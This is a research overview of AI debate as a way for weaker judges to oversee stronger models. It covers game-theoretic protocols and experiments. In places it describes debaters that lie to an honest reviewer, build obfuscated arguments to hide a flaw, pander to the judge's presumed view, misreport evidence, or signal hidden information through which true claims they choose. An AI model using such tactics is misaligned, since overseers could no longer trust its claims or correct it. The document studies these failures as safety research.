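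*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalizes the condition. One debater's reward is the probability that the judge accepts a claim, and the other's is the probability that the judge rejects it. A protocol counts as successful only if the debater with the correct answer can secure the larger reward whatever the opponent does.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that the number of debaters can matter too. Each debater knows which of two answers is true and wants the human to choose the answer it gave, and the human adds up the evidence presented for each. With two debaters, both tell the truth if it is slightly easier to support than the false answer and lie if it is slightly harder, even if they would slightly prefer the human to be wrong in the first case or right in the second. With three debaters, that slight preference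 decides the outcome instead, because one answer always has more speakers and the extra speaker's evidence outweighs the truth's small advantage or disadvantage.

### Evidence that nobody can forge

Economists studied opposed advocates long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition reveals all the relevant information when the parties can hide evidence but can't forge it.

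Suppose the AI system has run five checks on the heart study and can choose which to show the reviewer. A reviewer who knows that all five exist, and knows what the system wants, can assume the worst about any missing check. The system then has to show every check that came out well, so the reviewer learns everything without an opponent. A reviewer who has never heard of the frailty check can't reason this way, but an opponent who wants the ministry to reject the study would show it. In equilibrium, the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Two opposed debaters always meet this condition when there are only two possible answers, so opposition can make up for a weak judge's lack of sophistication.

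The result depends on evidence that nobody can forge, and AI debate only partly meets this assumption. Debaters can't forge a pixel, a quotation from the patient records or a program that the judge can rerun, but they can falsely claim that "adjusting for income would make no difference". Bowman therefore wants debaters to support their factual claims with scientific papers or code that the judge can check. Debate is of little use where no such evidence exists. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

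The parties may also have to choose which checks to run before knowing the results. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) found that parties in a zero-sum game reveal everything if their rewards are nonlinear enough in the judge's belief. A win-or-lose reward meets this condition when there are two answers. The debater who is behind loses nothing by running another check, and the result might reverse the verdict.

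A reward equal to the judge's confidence is linear, so it doesn't meet the condition. A debater who doesn't know how a check will turn out expects it to leave the judge's confidence unchanged on average, and so expects to gain nothing by running it. The graded reward that discourages gambling therefore also weakens the incentive to investigate. A designer might reward debaters separately for running checks, or use the graded reward only where the debaters already know the evidence.

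### Why two advocates can beat one neutral investigator

Finding evidence also takes effort, and a judge may not be able to tell how hard anyone looked. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can then be better to hire two people with opposite causes than one neutral investigator. Suppose the ministry can extend the drug to more patients, restrict it, or leave its guidelines alone. Searching for further benefits and searching for harms each take one unit of effort and succeed 40% of the time. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the guidelines stay as they are. The ministry can base payment only on its own decision.

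A single investigator who is paid whenever the guidelines change has a weak incentive to search twice. One search changes the guidelines 40% of the time. Two searches change them only when exactly one succeeds, or 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the payment is at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 units. The ministry would then pay an average of 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 units for two units of work.

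Now suppose one advocate is paid only if the ministry extends the drug, and another only if the ministry restricts it. Each succeeds 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time, so a payment of about 4.2 units covers the effort, and the average total cost falls to 2 units. Tirole (1993) used the same reasoning in *The Internal Organization of Government* to explain why governments have separate ministries that each argue for a particular interest.

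AI debate fits this model in one respect, since the debaters' reward depends on the verdict. Effort doesn't burden an AI as it does a person, but training will strengthen a habit of searching for flaws only if finding them raises the reward. An AI working alone usually lowers its reward by finding a flaw in its own study. Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that advocates can't forge evidence. That holds for the patient records but not for everything a debater might say about them.

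It also matters what counts as a win. In *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), evidence arrives over time. Once the first advocate has found evidence of benefits, the best the second can do is persuade the ministry to leave the guidelines alone. If the second advocate isn't rewarded for that outcome, they stop looking for evidence. A critic of the heart study is in a similar position, because showing that the study is flawed doesn't show that the drug is useless. The critic should therefore be rewarded when the judge finds the study's claim unproven, not only when the judge concludes that the drug doesn't work.

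### A judge who can hear only part of the evidence

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the best debate rules when a listener has time for only two pieces of evidence. Five equally important facts each favour one side, and the right verdict is the one that most of them support. Both debaters know all five facts, can't lie, and may cite only facts in their own favour. The best rule leads to the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible patterns of facts.

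With only one speaker, the listener makes four mistakes under the best rule. In the heart study, the listener might put the checks on smoking, frailty and income in one group and those on excluded patients and missing records in another. The speaker wins by citing two favourable checks from the same group, which anyone with three favourable checks can do. The four mistakes are the cases where only two checks are favourable and both are in the same group.

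Two debaters who speak at the same time do slightly worse, with at least five mistakes. If one speaks and the other replies, the best rule leads to only three. Having two opposed debaters therefore helps here only when one can reply to the other.

Under the best rule, the strength of a reply depends on which argument it answers, even though all five facts matter equally. Glazer and Rubinstein found a similar pattern among students. They described a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals, in which an opponent had cited a decline in Bangkok. Half of the 38 students chose Manila as the best reply, over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a debater who skips the nearest comparison seems to admit that education declined there too.

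The assumption that nobody can lie doesn't hold for AI debaters, and a human judge may not apply such a rule consistently. But the paper also describes a debate in which the first speaker may lie and the listener never makes a mistake. The first speaker names three facts and says they are all favourable. The second wins by proving that one of them isn't. If most of the facts favour the first speaker's side, all three claims can be true, but otherwise at least one must be false. This is close to what Irving and colleagues want from AI debate, since a debater can lie but an opponent can expose the lie. It works only if the opponent knows the facts well enough to find the false claim and can prove to the judge that it is false.

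### When competition hides information

Competition can also reduce what a judge learns. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Each company can let patients find out whether its drug works for them, or keep quiet. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. If both companies keep quiet, each sells to 25% of the patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so both keep quiet, although they would reveal more if they colluded.

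The problem disappears if each company can also run trials of its rival's drug. More generally, competition can't reduce information in their model if each party could provide on its own whatever information they could all provide together. AI debate can meet this condition if both debaters have the same records, code and computing power. A critic of the heart study who sees only the finished paper can't reveal what the raw records would show.

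Two further assumptions may fail in AI debate. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that providing information takes no resources and that no party can drown out another with useless messages. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence takes resources, an extra party can leave the listener worse off, because each party has less reason to disclose evidence if others do. An AI system can also produce a hundred pages of argument for a judge who has time to read three, though limiting the length of each statement prevents the crudest version of this.

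In a laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing senders revealed more information in total than one sender did. The experiment tested the incentive to reveal information, but not what happens when one sender is far better at arguing.

### Unequal skill and the human debater

In these models, a fact has the same force whoever presents it. Real debaters differ in how well they find, explain and attack arguments. A simple calculation shows how such differences affect the honesty condition. Let the truth add 0.8 to the honest side's log-odds of winning, and let the opponent's extra skill subtract $s$. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so zero means an even contest.) The honest side then wins with probability

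$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.8 - s)}}$$

The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration. Elo ratings measure skill on the same kind of scale, with one unit of log-odds equal to about 174 points.

| Opponent's extra skill, $s$ | In Elo points | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 69 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 139 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 261 | 33% |
| 2.5 | 434 | 15% |

Suppose the reviewer of the heart study is right that the effect is spurious, and debates an AI system with an advantage of 1.5. The system gets an average reward of 0.5 from the coin toss if it agrees with the reviewer, but wins 67% of the time if it defends the false result. Training on these rewards would teach the system to defend its study even when a human has correctly found the flaw. A bonus for agreeing could make agreement the better choice for the system, but it would also give the two sides a reason to agree on something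 false.

The judge's overall record could hide this problem. When the AI system is right, its skill and the truth both help it, and it wins 91% of the time. If each side is right equally often, the judge picks the truth in 62% of debates. A developer who looked only at this figure would think the honesty condition held.

The incentive could also change during training. A system that begins as the reviewer's equal has good reason to be honest, but as it improves, $s$ passes 0.8 and lying to an honest reviewer starts to earn more reward than honesty. The only outward sign might be that the system wins more often, which would also happen if it were getting better at finding the truth. So a human shouldn't debate a much stronger AI directly if the verdict will train that AI.

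This is why proposals for debate usually match two equally strong AIs and make the human the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest having a model debate a copy of itself, because a stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker one couldn't refute. Both sides then improve together, so $s$ stays near zero however far they surpass the judge.

Equal skill doesn't guarantee the truth an advantage. Two skilled debaters might find more of each other's mistakes, but a dishonest one might also build an argument so long and complex that its equal can't locate the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Training can also cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues describe how two debaters might both become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. Training against older versions may help, since some of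 them still lie.

### Whether models argue better for what they believe

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers and count a debater as lying if it defends the wrong one. But a debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer might defend it as persuasively as an honest debater defends the right one. Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore measured models' beliefs before having them debate (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025).

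They began with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether advanced AI is a threat to humanity. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winners. In the main comparison, the models argued both sides of each question.

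All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lies are harder to defend. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against that model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The models also cited more evidence and attacked their opponents more when they argued against their beliefs.

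The higher ratings may have a simpler explanation. In the debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. This suggests that the judge's own opinion decided many of the debates. If the debaters tended to share that opinion, they would win more often when arguing for their beliefs, even if they argued equally well for either side.

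The effect of skill was easier to see. o3 won more than 70% of its debates although it argued each side equally often. That win rate corresponds to log-odds of at least 0.85, slightly more than the 0.8 calculated above for the effect of truth. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge also favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Irving and colleagues had expected that order might matter, and suggested simultaneous statements or a second debate with the order reversed.

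Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to argue. The models often switched to the judge's presumed view when told that the judge was likely to disagree with them, but rarely switched when given no description of the judge. Debaters that pick answers to please the judge are a serious problem for the version of debate in which nobody has to lie, because both may choose the same popular falsehood and neither would refute it.

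These results don't show whether debate leads to true verdicts, since the questions had no established answers. The judge was an AI only somewhat weaker than the debaters, and a consistent answer is weak evidence that a model believes anything. Carro and colleagues also didn't train the models to win. With practice, a model might learn to defend positions it rejects as persuasively as those it holds.

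## Setting rules so that a long argument can be checked

The honest side may lose a debate even when the debaters are equally skilled and the judge is fair, because the argument is too long for anyone to find the mistake in it. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters could handle long arguments by following only the line of smaller claims they disagree about. Alice, who defends the heart study, splits each claim into parts, and Bob picks the part he thinks is false. If every claim splits into ten, six rounds narrow a million small claims to one. The judge reads only that one, so Bob has to pick the part that contains the mistake in every round.

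### A flaw that neither side can locate

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described what happened when people debated physics problems before judges who were weak at physics. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, a debater might use a vague term early on and decide later what it had meant. Under the new rules, the opponent could cross-examine a copy of the debater, saved at the moment of the original statement, which couldn't know what meaning had since become convenient. (Nobody can copy a person, so in human debates a teammate who had read only the earlier part could answer instead.)

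They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors smaller than itself and splits this claim into two parts, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above X. At least one part must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which part to attack could factor the number. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

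Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might see through this example, because a search for factors looks different from an ordinary proof. But they also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these would prove F, so one of them must be false, but each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can split each of them in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, and exactly one of them is false.

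Something similar could happen with the heart study. Suppose Bob runs the study's code on car accidents, which the drug can't prevent, and gets a result showing that the drug prevents those too. Bob now knows that the study contains an error but not where it is. Alice lists a hundred processing steps and claims that each is correct. If Bob has to attack one, he will probably pick a sound step and lose.

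The judge can't simply side with whoever suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest critic could make the same complaint about a sound study. Length doesn't show which side is lying, because honest arguments can also be long. When Barnes and Christiano drew out an honest physics argument, less than half of it took about 30 steps. The largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

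Some researchers concluded that a long argument deserves trust only if checking steps at random would probably turn up a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be short enough for someone to check most of it, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it, and researchers have tried both approaches in later protocols.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limit debate to arguments short enough to write out in full. Alice writes down every step, each small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads them all and names one he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and Bob wins if it is wrong. Bob no longer has to guess which branch contains the flaw, because he can examine every step.

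The debater with the right answer can then win no matter what the opponent does or how much computing power it has, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Arguing honestly takes only slightly more computation than solving the problem, and the judge's work doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to these limits on both the debaters' and the judge's work.

People often disagree about a step, so in another version of the protocol, a debater estimates the probability that a person would agree with it. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because she considers it badly flawed, and estimates a 75% chance that a person would agree. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

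The number of people needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. It depends on a quantity $K$, which measures how strongly small errors in Alice's estimates can affect the final answer. Even with $K = 1$, the published rules require $192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100$ answers about the disputed step, or nearly 20 million. Researchers rarely try to keep such numbers small when proving a theorem, so a practical version might need far fewer answers.

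Writing everything out is the greater difficulty. For the heart study, Alice would have to justify every line of code and every excluded patient in terms a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often rightly 90% confident of something they can't justify in this way because their confidence comes from experience. An AI system that has learned from millions of medical records may be in the same position.

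### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to splitting claims in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but no longer expect Bob to find the flaw. They first released the protocol in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until the last round, when the judge rules on the claim they have reached.

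Alice gains the amount by which Bob's probability was off if she named the right direction, and loses that amount if she named the wrong one. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. In the earlier rounds, Bob's next set of estimates takes the place of the judge's ruling, so he also loses reward when he contradicts himself.

Suppose again that the heart study has 100 steps that must all be correct, that exactly one is wrong, and that neither debater knows which. Bob can state that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step has a 99% chance of being correct. These estimates are consistent, since he expects exactly one wrong step in a hundred. Alice now has to name a step for which 99% is the wrong probability. If she picks one at random and calls the estimate too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case. Her average gain is

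$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

So Alice earns nothing from a flaw that she can't locate either.

Now suppose that all 100 steps are correct and Bob is the dishonest one. He can give the same estimates as before. Alice knows that every step is right, so she calls one of the estimates too low and gains 0.01 points. Bob loses only 0.01 points, even though he was completely wrong about the study.

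The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing. The hundred-step argument has $\rho = 100$, because a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to overturn the conclusion completely.

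A more robust argument for the drug might rest on the published literature. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support the drug, and both sides accept that a majority settles the matter. To deny that most papers support it, Bob must expect that at least 17 of the 66 don't, so he must give at least one of them a 26% chance or more of not supporting it. Alice picks that paper and gains at least 0.26.

The rewards also grow from round to round, so that a debater never gains overall by lying early. With $\rho = 4$ and a single round of splitting, Alice begins with 1/16 of a point if Bob agrees with her answer. Bob can save that sixteenth by denying a true answer, but he then loses at least a quarter of a point, either because the judge rules against his later estimates or because those estimates contradict his first one.

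The guarantee is weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate in two ways. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong debater on a particular one. It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best response. Alice commits first because the proof builds Bob's estimates around the patterns that her particular strategy could exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice.

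In that equilibrium, Alice answers more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly, provided that on nearly all questions she can solve all the parts and her arguments are stable. This requirement is strict, since a 95% guarantee with $\rho = 4$ and three rounds of splitting allows each condition to fail on at most one question in 25,600.

The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and the procedure that constructs him uses the correct answers, which nobody has. The bound on his computing power also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts Alice splits each claim into. For ten parts this factor is about a billion, so she can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

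If Alice has no stable argument, Bob can defeat her even when she is right, and the developer learns nothing from the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail, since an unstable argument for a false answer loses too. An early version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the mistake.

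### Rejecting arguments that depend on one fact

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have also published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. As described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into parts and states which are true. Bob can then show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, using probabilities that the rules prescribe, and the debate continues with that part. A human judges the last part.

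Their main example is a claim that holds if a majority of papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is in fact false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be among those she has misreported. Bob checks one at random from her two thirds, so he catches a lie with probability at least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false report could have produced the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding the false report, so he rejects the argument as too sensitive. The table shows how quickly the risk changes between these cases.

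| Supporting papers that Alice reports, out of 99 | False reports she needs if the claim is wrong | Chance that one random check finds a false report | Sensitivity $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |

If the rules set a limit of 4, Alice has to report at least 66 supporting papers.

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from theoretical computer science that equals the stability measure $\rho$. A "block" is any set of parts that would reverse the conclusion if their answers all changed together. To find $\rho$, Bob weights the parts so that every block weighs at least 1, and $\rho$ is the smallest total weight that allows this. In the 66-paper case, any 17 papers form a block, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

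Bob then picks a part with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false reports would reverse it, so those reports form a block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of $\rho$, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. The same reasoning works for any rule that links the parts to the conclusion, not only for majorities.

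Bob doesn't need to know anything about heart drugs to do this. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts, and a computer program could do that for a rule as simple as a majority vote. This makes the protocol unusually well suited to debates where one side is much more capable than the other. Alice can't out-argue Bob, because he makes no arguments of his own, and the guarantee holds however capable she is.

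The guarantee also holds for each question separately. If Alice has a stable argument for the right answer and can solve all its parts, she always wins by presenting it honestly. If her answer is wrong, Bob catches her with at least a fixed probability, whatever strategy she uses. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, so Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice. They expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate.

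Their theorem doesn't cover true claims that have no stable argument, and for those claims the rules can reward exaggeration. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the drug. If Alice reports this honestly, she loses at once. If she reports 66 instead, a single random check exposes her with probability 16/66, or about 24%, so she wins 76% of the time. Her conclusion is right, but training would teach her to misreport the evidence. Requiring her to pass ten independent checks would reduce her chance of winning to 6%. The developer could also let her withdraw a claim as unproven, with a smaller penalty than for a false report.

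### How many checks it takes

If the debate has several rounds of splitting, Bob must pick a false part in every round to expose a wrong answer. With $d$ rounds, he does this with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. Checking the whole argument would mean judging $q^d$ small claims. The table compares $1/\rho^d$ with $q^d$ for $\rho = 4$ and $q = 99$.

| Rounds of splitting, $d$ | Small claims in the whole argument, $99^d$ | Debates per expected catch, at most $4^d$ | Debates for a 95% chance of at least one catch |
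|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | 191 |
| 4 | 96,059,601 | 256 | 766 |

Three rounds let a judge test an argument with nearly a million small claims by answering only 191 questions, but that number quadruples with every extra round, and the incentive to be honest weakens at the same rate. At three rounds, an honest Alice wins every debate, while a dishonest one might win 63 out of 64. Noise in training could hide such a small difference, as it could with a judge who is barely better than chance.

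Cleverer rules can't do much better if they rely only on human answers. Li and colleagues prove that if every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the small claims are all different questions, any such method needs at least $(1 - 2\delta)\rho^d$ human answers to be right with probability $1 - \delta$. That is about 58 answers for 95% reliability in the three-round example. The bound applies to each particular argument, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge, and both can see every part.

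This is because a judge who asks fewer questions will rarely look at some of the blocks. If people answered differently about the claims in one of these blocks and the same way about everything else, the correct verdict would be reversed, but the judge would usually see exactly the same answers.

Computer scientists have avoided similar limits for ordinary computations by using the code of the computation being checked. Nobody has the code for human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods would work there. They leave open whether a protocol could do better by making more use of Bob's own ability to solve problems.

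So there is still no good protocol for arguments that are both very long and sensitive to every step. If 99 parts must all be true, $\rho$ is 99 and random checking saves no work. Mathematical proofs have this form, and so do many contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost a company millions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. The heart study contains both kinds of claim, since one bug in its code could reverse the result even if many papers agree with it.

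### What the theorems assume

All three protocols treat human judgement on the smallest questions as correct, or at least correct on average. If Alice knows which small questions people get wrong, she can confine her false reports to those, and the random checks will never expose her. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, but whoever chooses and pays the judges must still deal with the mistakes that most people share.

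The parties also have to accept the rule that connects the parts of the argument to its conclusion. A debate might correctly establish that 66 of 99 papers support the heart drug and still mislead the ministry about the drug, because companies have left their unfavourable trials unpublished. Buhl and colleagues point out that Alice might also define a term differently in different parts, and a judge who sees only the last claim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination helps with this, but neither prover-estimator debate nor the newer protocol includes it. Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that they can use this choice to convey other information to the judge.

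Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind when they sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, but they left the space for evidence of stability blank. They also doubt that step-by-step arguments can capture everything a good researcher knows, such as which projects are worth pursuing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful about empirical science and law, where conclusions usually draw on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

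Finally, a theorem about an equilibrium is useful only if training reaches that equilibrium. The best evidence Buhl and colleagues offer that it will is that computers can quickly solve leader-and-follower games small enough to list every strategy. A debate between language models is far too large for that, and training might settle on strategies that neither model can improve with small changes, even though a much better one exists. A model might also avoid some strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. One test Buhl and colleagues propose is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward doesn't fall much, Bob probably wasn't missing any strong replies.

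The safety case that Buhl and colleagues set out in 2025 also allows for some wrong answers after training. It covers an AI research assistant that works in a data centre with no outside connection and that its developers reset after about 12 hours of work. Training by debate continues throughout, and the argument holds only if a small number of mistakes could not cause serious harm. They judged that the case was not yet strong, partly because most experiments had used much simpler debates that rarely split claims into smaller ones.

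## Testing whether debate helps a weaker judge

The guarantees for debate assume that judges recognise a real flaw when someone points it out, and that training teaches critics to find such flaws rather than just sound as if they have. Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly with AI judges, because training takes far more verdicts than people could give.

### What to measure

A designer needs to know how often the judge is right with and without a debate, and whether the difference changes as training makes the debaters better at winning or as they become more capable than the judge.

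Counting correct verdicts isn't enough. Suppose 70 of 100 heart studies are sound. A judge who accepts every study is right 70% of the time without reading any of them. Another judge accepts 60 of the 70 sound studies and rejects 20 of the 30 flawed ones, and is right 80% of the time. The second judge is far more useful, but accuracy puts them only ten points apart. Elasky and colleagues therefore use a measure called macro-F1, which gives both kinds of verdict equal weight. For each kind,

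$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of such verdicts that are right and $R$ is the share of such studies that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. The first judge gets 0.82 for sound studies and 0 for flawed ones, which averages 0.41. The second gets 0.86 and 0.67, which averages 0.76.

The result also depends on what the designer compares debate with. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, weak judges answered 19.6% of the exam questions correctly on their own and 49.2% after a debate. But on every question, one of the two debaters was right, so picking between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Across twelve combinations of judge, debaters and exam, accuracy after a debate ranged from 32.6%, which is worse than chance, to 69.2%.

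### Why the early results looked stronger

Most early experiments used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2022, human judges did no better after debates of one or two turns. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hired members of New York University's debating team to argue, and the judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a similar result that Akbir Khan and colleagues got in 2024 with language models as debaters. The judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which a developer would want to see before training debaters to win.

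A team led by Samuel Arnesen then trained a model for these debates, and judges again did better as the debaters' skill increased (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). But when Zachary Kenton and other Google DeepMind researchers tried a wider range of tasks in 2024, including some where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the benefits were smaller and less consistent.

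The hidden stories probably explain much of this difference. The debaters could show the judge quotations that the experimenters had verified as genuine, so even a weak judge learned something it could not have worked out by reasoning alone. This setup resembles the economists' models in which nobody can forge evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the story too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding the relevant passage rather than from checking an argument.

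The reviewer of the heart study already has the patient records and the code, but lacks the time and skill to work out what several thousand lines of code do. A quotation from line 2,310 doesn't help much with that. An experiment that hides the records would therefore make debate look more useful to this reviewer than it is.

Making consultants defend wrong answers half the time also made debate look better by comparison. The AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment believed its consultants about 90% of the time. A judge who believes consultants at that rate, whichever answer they defend, is right exactly half the time, so debate could do better without being very informative.

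### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues removed both of these advantages. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the consultant defended its own answer. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with that answer. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, and didn't train any of the models. The table gives the change in macro-F1, in hundredths, and the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

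| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks for itself (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
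| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The range for the third pairing comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. The small changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

Where debate helped, it was mainly because the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. The judge rejected right answers about as often under both methods. Accepting wrong answers does more harm in training than rejecting right ones.

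In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at marking answers right or wrong when each worked alone. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this. All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage wasn't enough to make a critic helpful. The two judges who weren't helped also did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it. Since the critic's lack of a lead and the judge's reduced checking occurred in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

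In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's judgement, so its verdicts could be only about as good as the critic's. These critics could agree with a correct answer and were not rewarded for winning. A critic that is rewarded more when the judge rejects an answer might be much less reliable.

The rebuttals made almost no difference to the judge, who reached the same verdict without them in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit as adding a critic, so the gain didn't come simply from giving the judge more to read. Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides. Results with other model judges have also been mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026)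 found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by about six points and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's by a similar amount.

### Training the debaters to win

These experiments tested models without training them further. A developer who uses the judge's verdicts as rewards will change the debaters, and a judge who can reliably judge untrained debaters may not be able to do so after thousands of rounds of training have exposed the judge's weaknesses.

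In 2026, Kenton and colleagues studied this change in the experiment where "Alice" solves mathematics problems and "Bob" criticises her solutions. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both parts, and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, divided a fixed reward between them with its votes. For comparison, they also trained Alice on the judge's votes without Bob, and separately on the real answers.

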